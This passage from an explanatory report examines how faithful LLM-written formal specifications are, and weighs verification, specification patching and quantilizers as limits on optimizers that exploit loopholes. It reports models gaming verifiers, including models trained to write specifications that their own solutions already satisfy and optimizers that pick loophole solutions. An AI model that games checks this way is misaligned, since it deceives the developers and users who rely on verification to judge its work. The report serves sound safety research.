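These programs were small and, more importantly, correct, so a model that described what the code did also described what the user wanted. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* by using 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 of them correct and 903 faulty. Each model saw the problem description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and had one attempt at writing a specification. A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail verification.

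| Model | Correct programs that verified (of 500) | Faulty programs that verified (of 903) | Faulty programs given a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 (14.6%) | 83 (9.2%) | 222 (24.6%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 (15.6%) | 69 (7.6%) | 219 (24.3%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 (25.2%) | 33 (3.7%) | 235 (26.0%) |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a faithful specification, whichever model wrote it. The dangerous cases are the 185 faulty programs that passed verification. The specification was too weak to expose the bug in 74 of them, and in the other 111 the faulty code misled the model into writing a specification that fitted the bug.

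Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that better models aren't proportionally more faithful, and the last column supports them. The other two columns are more encouraging, since they suggest that passing verification is much stronger evidence of correctness under GPT-5.5's specifications than under GPT-5.4-mini's. If half of all programs were correct, a program that verified would be correct 87 percent of the time under GPT-5.5's specification and 61 percent under GPT-5.4-mini's. GPT-5.5's specifications were still often wrong or unprovable, though it may have done better than the table shows, because the researchers couldn't classify 303 of them, many of them complicated. The tests used to classify specifications also agreed only moderately with human judgment.

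The study also found that specifications closer to the description can be harder to prove. In one problem, a diamond of cells grows by one layer at each step, and the program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1 as the number of cells. A model that saw only the code wrote a specification requiring the result to equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, which verified at once. A model that also saw the description defined the count step by step, and the verifier couldn't prove that this count equals the formula. Over all correct programs and models, 22.7 percent verified when the model saw only the code, and 18.5 percent when it also saw the description. So a developer who generates many specifications and keeps whichever one verifies is selecting for specifications that copy the program.

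In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote an acceptable Rocq specification for only 46 of the 164 problems. This measure is flawed because a specification counted as acceptable only if the same model could prove that it accepted every correct test output. The model managed this for only 50 problems when experts had written the specifications, so by this measure its own specifications did nearly as well as theirs.

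Measurements of specification quality can be misleading. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four specification-writing systems on 350 Lean tasks. They also wrote a specification by hand that accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one in output tests, even though its precondition excluded every input the program had to handle. Their tests of model output didn't measure how often models write such specifications. Of 469 specifications that their software recorded as not passing the behavioral tests, 357 had run into errors in the testing software.

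They also noticed a fault in one of the benchmark's reference specifications, for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. A misplaced condition makes the whole requirement apply only when a is 0, so the specification accepts an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. Vacuity detection would have caught this, because replacing the area formula with "false" changes nothing.

### Intent formalization

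Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, argues that turning informal wishes into checkable specifications, which he calls intent formalization, deserves its own research program. It can produce a few tests that settle the most likely misunderstandings, assertions that run with the program, or full specifications for a verifier. In the most complete form, specifications written in specialized languages are detailed enough to generate the code. One such system, 3DGen, works from the prose standards for network messages and has produced verified parsers for 20 formats. A fixed procedure generates its code from the specification, so no optimizer chooses among the programs that pass, but an error in the specification would still end up in the parser.

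Lahiri also suggests that specification quality rises with model capability, based on GPT-4 writing considerably better postconditions than GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, though all three models are now old. Yang's results are consistent with this, with 7 acceptable specifications from GPT-4o and 46 from Gemini 3 Pro, but much of that difference came from syntax. Only 15 percent of GPT-4o's specifications compiled, compared with 78 percent of Gemini's. Together with the falling rate of false passes in Wang and Chen's study, these results make it fairly likely that better models write better specifications. They don't show that specifications improve as quickly as the optimizers that exploit them, and none of these studies ran an optimizer against the specifications it collected.

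Lahiri considers validation the central bottleneck, since only the user can say whether a specification is right. He also lists real systems, with their side effects and concurrency, as an open problem, because most work so far concerns short, self-contained functions.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to repair by patching in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If people add a penalty to rule out an optimizer's best option, X, and everything they think of as part of X, the optimizer may next choose X′, the option most like X that escapes the penalty. Arbital illustrates this with a series of attempted fixes to an AI system told to produce human happiness. Such a system might, for instance, drug people. After a ban on drugs, it might stimulate their brains with electrodes, because the ban would not change the goal that made drugs attractive.

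The sorting example at the start of this report follows this pattern until the author requires the output to be an ordered permutation of the input, which for whole numbers leaves only the right answer. The patches end there because sorting is a function from inputs to outputs that the author can specify completely. The same is true of any goal of the form "return f(x)", provided that f has a definition in logic and only the output matters. The definition can be very slow to compute, like the Fibonacci function in Dafny's guide, and still serve as the specification for a fast program.

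Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against patches that forbid the behavior people have just seen. A rule against returning all zeros, for example, still allows all ones. The permutation requirement states what the output must be, so it rules out infinitely many wrong outputs, including ones nobody has imagined. Helff's renaming test had a similar effect on the train puzzles. People also don't have to close every loophole. An optimizer that maximizes speed will return a program that does the intended task once every remaining loophole is slower, but only until a stronger optimizer finds a faster loophole.

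Nobody has a definition of goals such as happiness or harmlessness, and there is no known point at which patches to their specifications end. Each patch covers only what people have thought of so far. Most software falls between these goals and tasks that can be fully specified. Engineers can often state completely what a sorting routine or a parser should return, and can add limits on time and memory, but they have no complete list of the ways a program might leak a secret. A sensible developer would let a strong optimizer work freely on the part of the task that has a complete specification and restrict it much more on the rest.

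### When one model writes both

If a developer lets the same model write the specification and the solution, the model can pass by writing a specification that its solution already meets, as the models trained by Yan and colleagues did. The 111 misled specifications show that something similar happens without any training to cheat. A second model could check the specification, but that model may need checking too.

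Wang, Chen and colleagues had each model work out the preconditions and postconditions from the description alone before it saw the code. On faulty programs, this raised the number of faithful specifications across the three models only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. They then let each model revise its work using the verifier's messages, with another model judging when to stop. The total rose to 799, but GPT-5.5 did best after the first revision and then got worse. The researchers suspect that further revision can pull a specification toward the faulty code.

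One way to stop the regress is to ask people to judge outputs. An AI system, or several rival ones, could search for programs that pass the specification but that people would reject. Users don't have to trust the system doing the search, because the verifier confirms that a program passes and a person can see what it does on a particular input. Each program found this way reveals a real gap in the specification. If the system reports none, gaps may still exist, because it may have missed them or not reported them. This is a serious limitation if the same model will later write the solutions.

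### Limiting the optimizer

Developers can limit how strongly the optimizer selects for a high score instead of trying to remove every loophole. In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method that starts from a distribution of outputs people trust, such as the programs that competent programmers would write. A quantilizer ranks these outputs by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by its original probability. If q is 1 percent, it in effect picks a random program from the best 1 percent of what those programmers would write.

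Suppose the trusted distribution produces output x with probability γ(x). The quantilizer leaves out the lower-scoring outputs and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. It therefore returns x with a probability Q(x) of at most γ(x)/q. Now let c(x) be the harm that x does, where c is never negative. The expected harm is

*Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (γ(x)/q)c(x) = (1/q) × Σ γ(x)c(x).*

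A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose 1 in 100,000 human-written programs has a back door that costs its users $1 million, or $10 per program on average. A quantilizer with q at 1 percent would then cost users at most $1,000 per program on average. If the program with the back door had the highest score, a maximizer would pick it every time and cost users $1 million.

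The bound holds even if nobody knows c, and it covers harms that no specification mentions, where proof gives no help. A quantilizer also achieves the highest average score of any method that gives this guarantee for every conceivable kind of harm. Such a method can't make any output more than 1/q times as likely as before, since the harm might come from that output alone. The average score is highest when the top-scoring outputs get as much probability as this limit allows, which is how a quantilizer assigns it.

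A search is a quantilizer if it draws candidates from a fixed generator and returns the first one the verifier accepts. Its score is pass or fail, and q is the acceptance rate. On the moderate task in the earlier table, 1.1 percent of attempts passed, so the search was about 91 times as likely to return a loophole solution as the generator was to produce one in a single attempt. On the hard task, about 0.1 percent passed, and the factor was nearly 1,000. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore weakens as tasks become harder to pass honestly. Training with the verifier's reward removes the guarantee unless the developers limit how far the model can move from the distribution they trusted.

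Quantilizing sacrifices some performance. The loss is small if scores in the trusted distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, where a quantilizer with q at 1 percent averages 99.5. But the bound limits brilliant outputs as much as harmful ones. If programmers would find a solution once in a billion attempts, the same quantilizer would produce it at most once in 10 million. Proving a conjecture that has been unsolved for decades requires an optimizer that goes far beyond what people normally produce. For that task, though, a careful statement and a checker like Comparator leave little to exploit.

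The guarantee also depends on the trusted distribution. If ordinary programs do serious harm once in 1,000 cases, a q of 0.1 percent allows that harm every time. In practice, developers would use a language model to imitate programmers, and if it produces some harmful output ten times as often as they do, the bound on that harm is ten times as high. The bound also weakens over long tasks if the system quantilizes each step separately. With five successive steps and q at 10 percent, a harmful sequence can become up to 10⁵ times as likely, because each step can multiply its probability by 10. Quantilizing the whole plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

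Developers can combine the two methods by verifying first and then quantilizing among the outputs that pass. If a tenth of the trusted outputs pass and the developers choose at random from the fastest 1 percent of those, no output becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it was. The proof rules out the failures they specified. The limit of 1,000 also covers the failures they missed, but it is useful only if those were much rarer than 1 in 1,000 among the trusted outputs.
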